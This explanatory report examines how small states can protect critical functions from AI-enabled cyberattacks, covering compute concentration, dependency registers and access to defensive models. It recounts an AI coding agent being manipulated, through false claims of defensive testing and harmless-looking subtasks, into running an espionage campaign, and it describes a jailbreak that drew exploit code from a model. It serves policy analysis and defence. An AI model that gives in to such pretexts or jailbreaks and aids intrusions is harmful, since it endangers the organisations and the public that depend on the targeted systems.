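# How small states secure themselves against frontier AI they cannot build

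## What makes a state small and why it cannot build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. These models write software, work through long documents and search program code for security flaws. A handful of companies in the United States and China build them. The rest of the world pays to use them over the internet, or downloads open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run on their own machines.

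Frontier AI models that can find security flaws for repair can also find them for attackers, so they matter to national security even in countries with no AI industry. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, with the agent doing an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) discuss that case alongside a June 2026 American export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. They call the United States and China producer states, and all other countries, to varying degrees, dependent states, because they use frontier AI made under another country's law.

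### Small by size, small by relationship

Most definitions of a small state are based on size. *Small States and the New Security Environment* (Brady and Thorhallsson, 2021) describes countries with little land, few people, a small economy and a weak military. There is no agreed threshold: the World Bank uses 1.5 million inhabitants, while the Forum of Small States, a caucus at the United Nations, uses about 10 million. The practical effects are easier to agree on. A small foreign ministry sends generalists to negotiate with specialists, the economy can depend on a single industry, and there are few research institutes to point out the government's mistakes.

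Other scholars, such as Steinmetz and Wivel in *Small States in Europe* (2010), define a small state as the weaker party in an unequal relationship, unable on its own to change how that relationship works. A country can then be small relative to one partner and large relative to another.

France is small under only one of the two definitions. No measure of size makes it small, since it has some 68 million people, nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. It also has a serious AI developer, Mistral, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts France among the countries without a frontier developer, because Mistral's models fall below the paper's threshold for estimated training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model). When Anthropic's models became unavailable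 in June 2026, the French president publicly warned that European governments could not build on models that might vanish overnight. He had no means of switching them back on, which made France the small state in relation to the companies and the government that control frontier AI.

The relational definition is more useful for the security questions that frontier AI raises, because a country is hurt by its inability to change the terms of the relationship. Size still matters because it determines how many people and how much money a government can put toward the problem.

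Middle powers have more weight than small states but lack the reach of the United States and China, the two producers of frontier AI. International-relations scholars have never agreed on where the category begins and ends. Schwab and colleagues define an "AI middle power" as a state that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or lawmaking gives it some say over how others' models are used.

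Most of the 2026 writing on countries that cannot build frontier AI is about middle powers, partly because they pass AI laws and announce large projects that researchers can study. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, tracks 185 government-backed "sovereign AI" projects. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90 percent of the disclosed money, and outside the top tier a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Middle powers also have more to bargain with. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, cites the Dutch company ASML, whose lithography machines are essential for making advanced AI chips, and proposes small coalitions of countries that each control a different part of the supply chain.

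The problem this literature describes is almost the same for smaller countries. Luxembourg and Germany both have to govern models that foreign companies build and that neither country can license at the source, and one order from Washington can cut off both. The proposed remedies suit smaller countries less well, because a country with no supply chain link to contribute adds little to a coalition of the kind Liu describes, and a link may belong to a company more than to its government. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) connect companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but connect production and operations within Switzerland to only one. They add that neither kind of connection establishes government control.

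Fixed costs are the other obstacle. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility for inference (running trained models) would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. A hundred million dollars is a little over one dollar per resident in Germany and about 250 dollars per resident in Iceland.

### Who has the computing power

The frontier companies in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, with Meta spending heavily to catch up. In China, they include Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stanford HAI (2026) used the broader category of notable models and counted 50 from the United States and 30 from China released in 2025.

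These firms differ from everyone else mainly in their access to specialised chips. Many publications put the combined American and Chinese share of AI computing power at 90 percent. That figure dates from May 2025, when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, uses customs records to track the chips themselves and estimates that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

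The two estimates measure different things, so the drop from 90 to 82 percent is not a sign that computing power is spreading. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news site's report on the October data, put it at 78 percent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026.

A data centre in a small country may well belong to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

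For a finance ministry, the scale of single sites and firms is more informative than the percentages. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip the industry uses as its standard measure of computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski count about 550,000 current-generation processors there, against about 100,000 in each of the "gigafactories" that the European Union plans to subsidise. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and cites testimony by OpenAI's president that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expected the biggest American technology companies together to spend about $670 billion that year.

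### What a frontier model costs

Estimates of training cost usually cover only the final training run, counting its electricity and the share of the chips' working life that it uses up. A 2024 Epoch AI study on that basis found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and projected runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's current dashboard shows faster growth since 2020, with cost rising by a factor of 3.5 a year and training compute by a factor of 5. Compute has grown faster than cost mostly because chips have improved, with performance per dollar rising about 49 percent a year since 2023.

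The cost of a frontier training run in late 2026 is less certain than these growth rates suggest. The leading companies no longer publish the details, and Epoch AI notes that its data on closed frontier models are thin after early 2025. In *The price of the frontier*, the commentator Poleg charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026. The chart puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. A tenfold increase in a little over three years means that the cost doubled each year, well short of the 3.5-fold annual growth rate. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario model, assumes a far higher cost of $1.5 billion for a frontier run in 2026.

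The best recent evidence favours the lower figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most Claude models released during the year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) saw this as bad news for any treaty that relies on watching the largest computing clusters, because smaller clusters might be enough to train frontier models.

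Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs roughly $170 million in computing time. An H100 chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run, so the training takes about 70 million chip-hours, and each chip-hour costs $2.50.

Norway or Singapore could pay $170 million for a final training run, so the price of that run alone does not explain why no small state has a frontier model. The final run is only the last and most visible expense. A developer first needs experiments to show what to train, and people who can interpret the results. Research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of development cost in Epoch AI's 2024 breakdown. Woodward and Rogoyski, relying partly on a consultancy's figures, put a cluster of 100,000 chips at three to five billion dollars, with a power supply of 130 to 180 megawatts. The resulting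 model is out of date within months. OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for the next one out of revenue and investors' money, but a government with a few million citizens has neither the customers nor the investors to do so.

South Korea, whose economy is much larger than most, offers an example of a determined national effort. CNAS lists A.X K1, a model that a consortium under SK Telecom trained from scratch on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips over about 73 days. Its 33 billion active parameters and 10 trillion word fragments of training text imply about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per word fragment. Kaplan places most of the year's Claude models below a level 50 times as high.

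The United Arab Emirates suggests that money is not the only obstacle. It has around eleven million people, has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has its own family of models, Falcon. But Woodward and Rogoyski find that it still relies on American chips and much American hardware expertise, remains exposed to American law, and had to accept limits on cooperation with China. They see no state other than the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Even those two depend on other countries for lithography machines and on Taiwan for chip fabrication.

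A small state can build a model comparable to older frontier models, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a training run costing tens of millions of dollars in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. Much defensive work, such as sorting through system logs or reviewing code, does not need the newest model, but attackers may well have it.

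### Older ideas about the weaker party

Well before frontier AI existed, scholars studied trade, alliances and war to work out how weak states live with strong ones. Several of their ideas closely fit the situation of small states that cannot build frontier AI.

In "Lilliputians' Dilemmas" (1969), Robert Keohane sorted states by the effect their leaders believe they can have on the international system. Leaders of a small power think it can never make a significant impact, alone or in a small group. Leaders of states in the next category up think they can have an effect by working through alliances and international organisations. Leaders can overestimate or underestimate their influence, but for AI it is still useful to ask first whether a developer would change anything if the country banned its model or bought a great deal of it.

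Peter Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) examines how seven rich European countries, among them Austria, Switzerland and Sweden, adjusted at home to economic shocks they could neither keep out nor make others pay for. They kept their markets open and compensated the losers through standing negotiations among government, employers and unions. By the same reasoning, a small state facing frontier AI would focus on what it can control, such as how fast its hospitals and power companies repair their software. But Katzenstein's countries had years to adjust to changes in world markets, while the June 2026 order took effect within days.

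Shelter theory, which Baldur Thorhallsson and colleagues developed at the University of Iceland, holds that domestic adjustment is not enough and that small states need political, economic and societal shelter from larger states or international organisations. According to Brady and Thorhallsson, shelter reduces risk before a possible crisis, helps the country absorb the shock, and helps it recover afterwards. In return, a protector tends to expect support for its foreign policy, and it may also set conditions on domestic policy, as the European Union and the International Monetary Fund strictly did in their rescue packages after 2008. Cases discussed later bear on whether this kind of shelter works against cyberattacks.

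Glenn Snyder's "The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics" (1984) describes what a state risks from its protector. The protector may abandon it by failing to help when it matters, or entrap it by dragging it into a quarrel over interests it does not share. Snyder's main point is that a firmer commitment to the alliance makes abandonment less likely but entrapment more likely, while keeping one's distance does the reverse. A country that ties its cyber defence to American models makes the United States less likely to abandon it but more likely to ask it to drop a Chinese supplier.

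States hedge to avoid that choice. Cheng-Chwee Kuik, writing in 2008 about how Malaysia and Singapore dealt with a rising China, described hedging as pursuing several policies with offsetting effects, so that no single outcome is ruinous. Singapore has done much the same with technology. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alibaba and Huawei among the firms that have invested or run programmes there. Hedging costs money, since the country maintains ties it may never need, and it lasts only as long as both rivals tolerate it.

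In "Norm Entrepreneurs" (2002), Christine Ingebritsen argued that the Scandinavian countries had changed how other states behave on the environment, conflict resolution and aid by proposing standards and following them at home first. Such norm entrepreneurs rely more on their reputation and well-drafted proposals than on military force. It is unclear from the Scandinavian record whether persuasion also works on private companies racing one another.

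In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how networks that look mutually beneficial give power to whoever has jurisdiction over their hubs. Their main example was the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. The controlling state can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Woodward and Rogoyski apply the chokepoint effect to the June 2026 order. The panopticon effect deserves as much attention from defenders, because a security team that asks a hosted model to examine its network sends a description of its weak points to a server under foreign law. Liu notes that the American Cloud Act can apply to data on American-owned servers outside the United States.

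### The problems to be solved

A small state's most pressing problem is defensive capability. Open-weight models that are useful for attacks circulate freely once a developer has released them, and attackers can misuse closed models through ordinary accounts. A country can therefore lose access to frontier models for its own defence, because of price, poor infrastructure or a foreign order, and still face attackers using models that are nearly as capable.

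A small state also has little influence over the rules for frontier AI. A few companies and two governments decide what a model can do and who may have it. Schwab and colleagues found that sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions had adopted provisions in at least three of the four areas they studied, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were legally binding. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty legally required developers to evaluate their models. These jurisdictions are influential, and most small states have less capacity to regulate AI.

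Small states also depend on a few suppliers or allies. More than three-fifths of the projects that CNAS tracks have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of these involve an American company. A national data centre with Nvidia chips reduces a government's reliance on American cloud services but increases its reliance on American hardware. The strongest defensive models come from the same few suppliers, so the quickest way for a country to improve its defences usually makes it more dependent on them.

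## Deciding what must keep working and what it depends on

A small state does not have enough security staff to protect every computer system equally well. Before looking for defensive AI, its government has to decide which functions must survive an attack and find out which suppliers they rely on. How strict the government needs to be depends on what attackers can now do, and the evidence on that changed quickly during 2026.

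### What AI has changed for attackers

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is still one of the best-described attacks run mainly by AI. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the Chinese group behind it got Claude Code, a coding agent, to take part by posing as staff of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests. The group's software broke each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours scanning the target, finding a flaw, writing the code to exploit it and getting in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins among the roughly thirty targets.

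Some of the agent's reports listed login details that did not work, and others presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check the results themselves. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weak points), which suggests that less skilled groups could assemble something similar. Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) note in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, an Estonian white paper, that independent commentators disputed how autonomously the model had worked.

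Laboratory trials give a better idea of how quickly AI is improving at cyber attacks. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. More computing time per attempt improved the results, with no sign of levelling off.

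Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the headline figures in March 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that, in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on the company attack to completing more than half of it, and that a full attempt cost about £65. No model completed the whole attack. The models were poor at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once, and their activity was noisy enough to detect fairly easily.

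Those figures were out of date within about two months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the institute's other network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* covers a later round in which GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the 32 steps, presumably on average over several attempts. Open-weight models were about seven months behind in that round.

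Both of AISI's networks are small and undefended, and the attacker starts from inside, so the trials measure what happens after a break-in that no one notices. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that includes some host defences, found AI systems far from reliable as end-to-end attackers. They missed hidden ways in, their results varied a lot from run to run, and they set off warning signals when defences interfered. A well-staffed bank can act on such signals, but a municipal water company with one IT employee is probably more like AISI's undefended networks.

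Since September 2026, much of the new evidence has come from attacks on real victims. Many attackers now use what security agencies call agentic offensive frameworks, in which a person describes the goal in ordinary words and AI agents plan and carry out the break-in. The framework currently attracting the most attention is ARTEX.

Switzerland is the most useful case for other small states. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports the country's first five confirmed attacks by AI agents, all from late November. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, though without major disruption. The smaller companies among the victims came forward voluntarily, so the true number may well be higher. In Italy, the national incident response team watched agents break into a large number of systems within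 a few hours.

The problem extends well beyond Europe. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, mentions AI-assisted attacks on government systems and banks in dozens of countries. In cases Canadian officials dealt with, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. Few small organisations could meet to decide on a response in that time. According to Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, the FBI now recommends containing such attacks automatically, with a human still approving payments.

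### Less time to repair, but mostly the same weaknesses

Speed matters most in the days after a software maker publishes a patch, because anyone who compares the program before and after can work out where the flaw was. Among widely exploited flaws, the average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from about two months in 2018-19 to five days in 2023, according to figures from the security company Mandiant that Raieste and colleagues cite. AI can hardly have caused most of that fall, since the models of August 2024 still made almost no progress on the British test network. But NCSC warned in May 2025 that the gap had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

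By November 2026 attackers had automated the whole sequence. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that continually compares widely used software before and after each patch, infers the flaw, drafts an exploit and runs it with no human involved. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Many AI-written exploits fail, but an attacker needs only one that works. On 21 October developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of which did not work.

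Fast patching does not protect against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers find before the software maker does. Google counted 22 in use in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025.

Most successful break-ins still start with basic weaknesses. Woodward and Rogoyski found that the AI-assisted campaigns known by mid-2026 relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. The NCSC titled its November guidance *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), and *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel".

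The volume of attacks rose, and the NCSC's account of it changed within the month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that at the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.

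It is now slightly too optimistic to conclude, as Woodward and Rogoyski reasonably did in the summer, that AI does not yet give attackers access where basic security is sound. Greig cites an Amazon report that hackers who breached several Asian universities had apparently used an AI framework called Cairn to discover a zero-day.

For a small state this is mostly good news, because changing a default password doesn't require a frontier model. The difficulty is that someone has to do it in so many places. At £65 an attempt, an attacker could try a thousand organisations for £65,000, roughly a year's pay for one security specialist. When skilled hackers were scarce, many targets in small countries were not worth their time, but that protection is disappearing.

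Raieste and colleagues expect attacks to do the most damage where they are easy to carry out and repairs are slow, as with medical devices, industrial controllers and the old software that much of government and banking runs on. Power grids and hospitals depend on this equipment, so a country cannot leave protecting it until last.

### The lesson Estonia drew from 2007

Estonia has thought for longer than most states about what must keep working. In late April 2007 its government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, and for about three weeks floods of junk traffic overwhelmed Estonian websites, including those of the government, banks and news media. *Estonia* (Sillero Illanes, Ramiro Troitiño and Kasper, 2026), a study for the European Commission's research centre, calls this the first coordinated large-scale cyberattack on a state. The attackers destroyed little, but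 Estonia had told its citizens to rely on online services, and for a time people could not reach their bank or read the news online.

The white paper of June 2026 reflects three features of those weeks. The attackers targeted private companies as well as ministries, so the paper's list of vital functions includes payment systems and telecoms. The attackers also had far more capacity than the defenders, so the authors advise a state to choose which functions to defend. Finally, the main harm was to public confidence. Raieste and colleagues argue that such campaigns aim to "make a country look broken to its own citizens", so keeping the most visible services running makes the attacks less worthwhile.

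Estonia's 2017 identity card flaw is a better guide to dependence on suppliers than the 2007 attacks, which came from outside traffic, much of which Estonian engineers could block. Researchers found the flaw in the cards' foreign-made chip, and the government suspended the certificates on some 750,000 cards. The country kept functioning because people had other ways to prove who they were. No one in Estonia could have repaired the chip's design, just as no one there could have restored Anthropic's models in June 2026.

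*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, a white paper often called Estonia's doctrine, has no legal force. The justice ministry's page for the paper describes it as a contribution to debate. Its authors include senior officials from the ministry and the national cyber agency, people from two banks and a university, and two executives of Nortal, a company that builds IT systems for governments and would gain from some of the recommendations. The first of the paper's six policies is to decide what must not fail, and much of the rest depends on it. The other five cover the hardening of shared services, security standards, the legal powers of defenders, their staffing, and openness with the public.

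### Three tiers and a test for entry

Raieste and colleagues sort a country's functions into three tiers by how long it can manage without them. They call the top tier the minimum viable state.

| Tier | Examples | Tolerable outage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable state | Identity registers, grid and water control, emergency lines, central-bank settlement | Minutes | Continuous independent audit, rehearsed fallback, a place in law |
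| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits, customs, ports, most work of large banks | Hours to days | Audits required by law, published recovery targets |
| Wider economy | Small firms, back offices of local government | Longer, within limits | Basic security rules enforced through procurement, insurance and consumer law |

A function belongs in the top tier only if losing it would, within minutes or hours, directly threaten life, public order, the constitution, the state's authority, the settlement of payments or trust across the whole nation. There must also be no acceptable way to keep it running temporarily in a slower or cruder form. Political importance alone does not qualify a function. Late tax refunds would embarrass a minister, but they can wait a few days.

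The second condition seems to conflict with the requirement that every top-tier function have a rehearsed fallback, possibly on paper. A paper procedure that works is a degraded mode, which would take the function out of the tier. A ministry that disliked the audits could use this argument to avoid them. The condition is best read as applying to the function without its fallback, so that a successful rehearsal does not lower its tier.

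Suppose that Velda, an invented country of two million people, applies the test to its emergency line. Answering calls clearly belongs in the top tier. The AI model that transcribes the calls and ranks them by urgency may not, because operators can go back to listening and typing. Velda therefore records the model as a dependency of the emergency line. In five years, the model may belong in the top tier too. If Velda cuts the number of operators because the model does half their work, those who remain will be unable to handle the calls manually, even if the handbook still describes how.

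Estonia's general crisis planning uses a different standard. ERR News' *Estonia must be self-sufficient for 30 days if outside links severed* describes a draft security policy under which the country must cope for at least 30 days if an enemy cuts it off by air, land and sea. The draft counts food and fuel among the essential needs, although a shortage of either takes longer than a few hours to threaten lives. A government needs both a list of what does harm fastest when it fails and a list of what it must sustain for a month. The 30-day rule is also the harsher test for AI, because a model hosted abroad is useless if the cables are cut, however reliable the supplier.

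### The register and the ways to source a function

Raieste and colleagues want the government to keep a plain register of each top-tier function's dependencies, listing the supplier, the supplier's location and the fallback if the supply fails. An entry for Velda's power grid might list the control software, an American model that sorts security alerts, and the data centre in a neighbouring country where the model runs. It would also list the fallback, two engineers who go through the alerts by hand, and note that they last rehearsed this in March.

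The register needs two columns for a supplier's location, one for the country where the data centre is and one for the country whose law governs its owner. A data centre in a friendly neighbouring country may belong to an American company under American law. If the register listed only the building's address, it would omit the government that can turn the service off.

The white paper lists four ways to source a function. The state can run it in-house, regulate a domestic supplier, pool the supply with allies under a treaty, or buy it commercially with the right to audit the supplier and end the contract. Velda can use any of the four for its AI, though none gives it everything it wants.

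If Velda runs a downloaded open-weight model on government machines, no foreign order can stop it, but Velda has to find the staff and replace the hardware. A domestic telecoms company could run the service, supervised by a Veldan regulator. If the company only resells an American model, though, Velda still depends indirectly on the American supplier. Pooling with allies spreads the cost, but in a regional attack every partner will need the same machines at the same time. Buying commercially gives Velda the strongest models, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the customers cut off by the June 2026 order had no contractual remedy. A right to end the contract would help Velda little unless it had another supplier ready.

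Raieste and colleagues argue that the systems a country builds around a frontier AI model are more of a strategic asset than the model itself. This is right for routine work. If Velda has built its alert-sorting system to work with any of several models, losing one is only a nuisance. The argument is less convincing for finding subtle flaws in grid software, because a weaker model may miss them.

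A government can defend any of the four choices in the right circumstances. The white paper is mainly concerned with functions for which nobody made a choice, such as one where a contractor picked a supplier ten years ago and everyone else assumed that someone had checked.

### Measuring how concentrated the dependence is

With a register in hand, Velda can put a number on its dependence. Competition authorities measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all suppliers:

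H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index, H, is 1 if one supplier has everything and 1/n if n suppliers have equal shares. Three American companies supply 40, 35 and 25 percent of Velda's critical AI use, measured by requests from top-tier functions. By company, H = 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625 = 0.345. The lowest possible value with three suppliers is 0.333, so Velda has spread its business about as evenly as it could. By jurisdiction, the United States supplies 100 percent, so H is 1.0.

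Which figure matters depends on how many companies are affected. A bankruptcy or a technical failure usually affects one. So did the June 2026 order, which would have cut off at most 40 percent of Velda's supply. An order covering all American developers would cut off all of it. Such an order is more plausible than it was. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval rights over who may use their most advanced systems.

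If Velda now moves 20 percent of its use to an open-weight model on its own machines, taking the same proportion from each company, the shares become 32, 28, 20 and 20 percent. H by company falls to 0.1024 + 0.0784 + 0.04 + 0.04, or about 0.261. H by jurisdiction falls to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and would do so however the 20 percent was divided among the American companies.

| Velda's arrangement | H by company | H by jurisdiction |
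|---|---|---|
| Three American suppliers (40, 35, 25) | 0.345 | 1.0 |
| The same, with 20 percent moved to a home-run model | 0.261 | 0.68 |
| The same, with the home-run model on a rented American cloud | 0.261 | 1.0 |
| Three suppliers, with a Chinese company in place of the smallest | 0.345 | 0.625 |

The figures can mislead. Giving a Chinese supplier a 25 percent share would lower the jurisdiction index slightly more than running a model at home would, but Velda would still control none of its own supply and might have a quarrel with Washington. The index is calculated from squared shares, so it doesn't reflect that some jurisdictions are more likely than others to cut a customer off.

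The index also does not account for what the suppliers have in common. If the companies with 40 and 25 percent both run their models in the same firm's data centres, one fault there stops 65 percent of Velda's supply. Counted by cloud provider, H is 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545 instead of 0.345. Velda should therefore calculate the index separately for each layer it depends on, and pay most attention to the layer with the highest figure.

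The most serious omission is the time it takes to switch suppliers. Velda has three suppliers, but its emergency line depends on one because the line's software works only with that company's model. H for the emergency line is therefore 1.0, and the other two suppliers cannot take over. If the line can tolerate ten minutes without transcription but needs six weeks to move to another model, losing its supplier could leave it without transcription for six weeks. In June 2026 the more widely used of Anthropic's two models was unavailable abroad for nearly three weeks. A single supplier that Velda can replace in five minutes would be safer than three that it cannot replace at all, so the register should list the time to switch next to the tolerable outage for every function.

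### How this step fails

The list of vital functions tends to grow because ministries that want money have a reason to claim that their systems are vital, and ministers are reluctant to dispute a colleague's claim. Raieste and colleagues want a legal cap but do not propose a number, and their own examples show how hard it would be to keep to one. They put court and property registers in the top tier. Few people would come to harm if the property register were down for a day, so the case for including it has to rest on nationwide trust, the loosest of the criteria. One could reasonably argue that forged entries would be far worse than an outage, but almost any ministry with a database could make the same argument.

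Raieste and colleagues call an untested fallback "a hope", so the number of fallbacks a state can rehearse is a rough guide to how many functions it should name. If Velda names 12 functions and rehearses each fallback twice a year, its small cyber agency runs one exercise about every two weeks. With 60 functions it would need more than two a week, and the exercises would soon become paperwork.

A short list can still fail if the register behind it is out of date. Developers retire AI models within months, suppliers change data centres, and a software company can add an AI feature to a product a hospital bought years ago, without a new contract to prompt a review. Staff also start using tools their employer never approved. Raieste and colleagues observe that a hand-drawn map of a country's systems is out of date the day after it is finished, and they recommend software that updates the map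 from the systems' code and network traffic.

Automatic mapping solves only part of the problem. Traffic records can show that the grid operator sends data to a certain server every night, but not who owns the company behind the server, which country's law applies to it or how long a replacement would take. A person still has to find that out and write it down. The finished map also shows the country's weak points, so the white paper proposes protecting it as a top-tier service. For the same reason, a hosted foreign model is a poor choice for maintaining it.

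Wrong entries in the register must also have consequences for someone. An annual reminder from the cyber agency is easy to ignore, so Velda's finance ministry could refuse to pay any supplier to a top-tier function until the function's owner has confirmed the entry and recorded the date of the last rehearsal. Owners would then update the register at least as often as invoices arrive.

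## Obtaining access to the strongest defensive models

Anthropic and OpenAI supply the strongest defensive models through trusted-access programmes, which give vetted defenders models or functions that the companies withhold from the public. To get access in 2026, a small state had to satisfy the supplier and, for almost three weeks in June, the US Department of Commerce.

### From fifty partners to two hundred

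On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eleven launch partners, all American, including Apple, Cisco, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the group. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

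OpenAI released its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week later. It briefed American agencies and allies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026), government applicants went through the same vetting as companies. So an intelligence partnership could bring a small state an early briefing, but not an exemption from vetting.

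On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, adding power, water and healthcare to the industries covered. By then organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic picked those whose software could cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

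This way of choosing works against small states. A complete failure of Iceland's population register would harm at most 400,000 people. Small states did gain indirectly, since a repair to Cisco's or Microsoft's software reaches customers everywhere. But nobody in Glasswing had a reason to examine software that only one small country uses, such as its tax system, and the country could not use Mythos to examine it without getting its own access to the model.

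Anthropic would not name the new members' countries. IDM, an Australian trade publication, repeats a Financial Times list of fourteen: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Only New Zealand and Switzerland have fewer than 10 million people. Iceland, Estonia, Norway and Singapore are missing, though the list leaves out at least one or two countries. The list also gives only the countries where Glasswing's new members are based. A Swiss member could be a multinational based in Basel, and its membership would not give the Swiss government access.

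### The shutdown of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public version, Claude Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Claude Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, had fewer. On 12 June Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either version.

Anthropic explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order applied inside and outside the United States, and even to the company's foreign employees. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

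The trouble had started with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw it had found. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick mentioned the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specifics.

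Anthropic then repeated the Amazon test on other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the order took a strong tool away from allied defenders while leaving Chinese and Russian intelligence with the ability that had caused the alarm.

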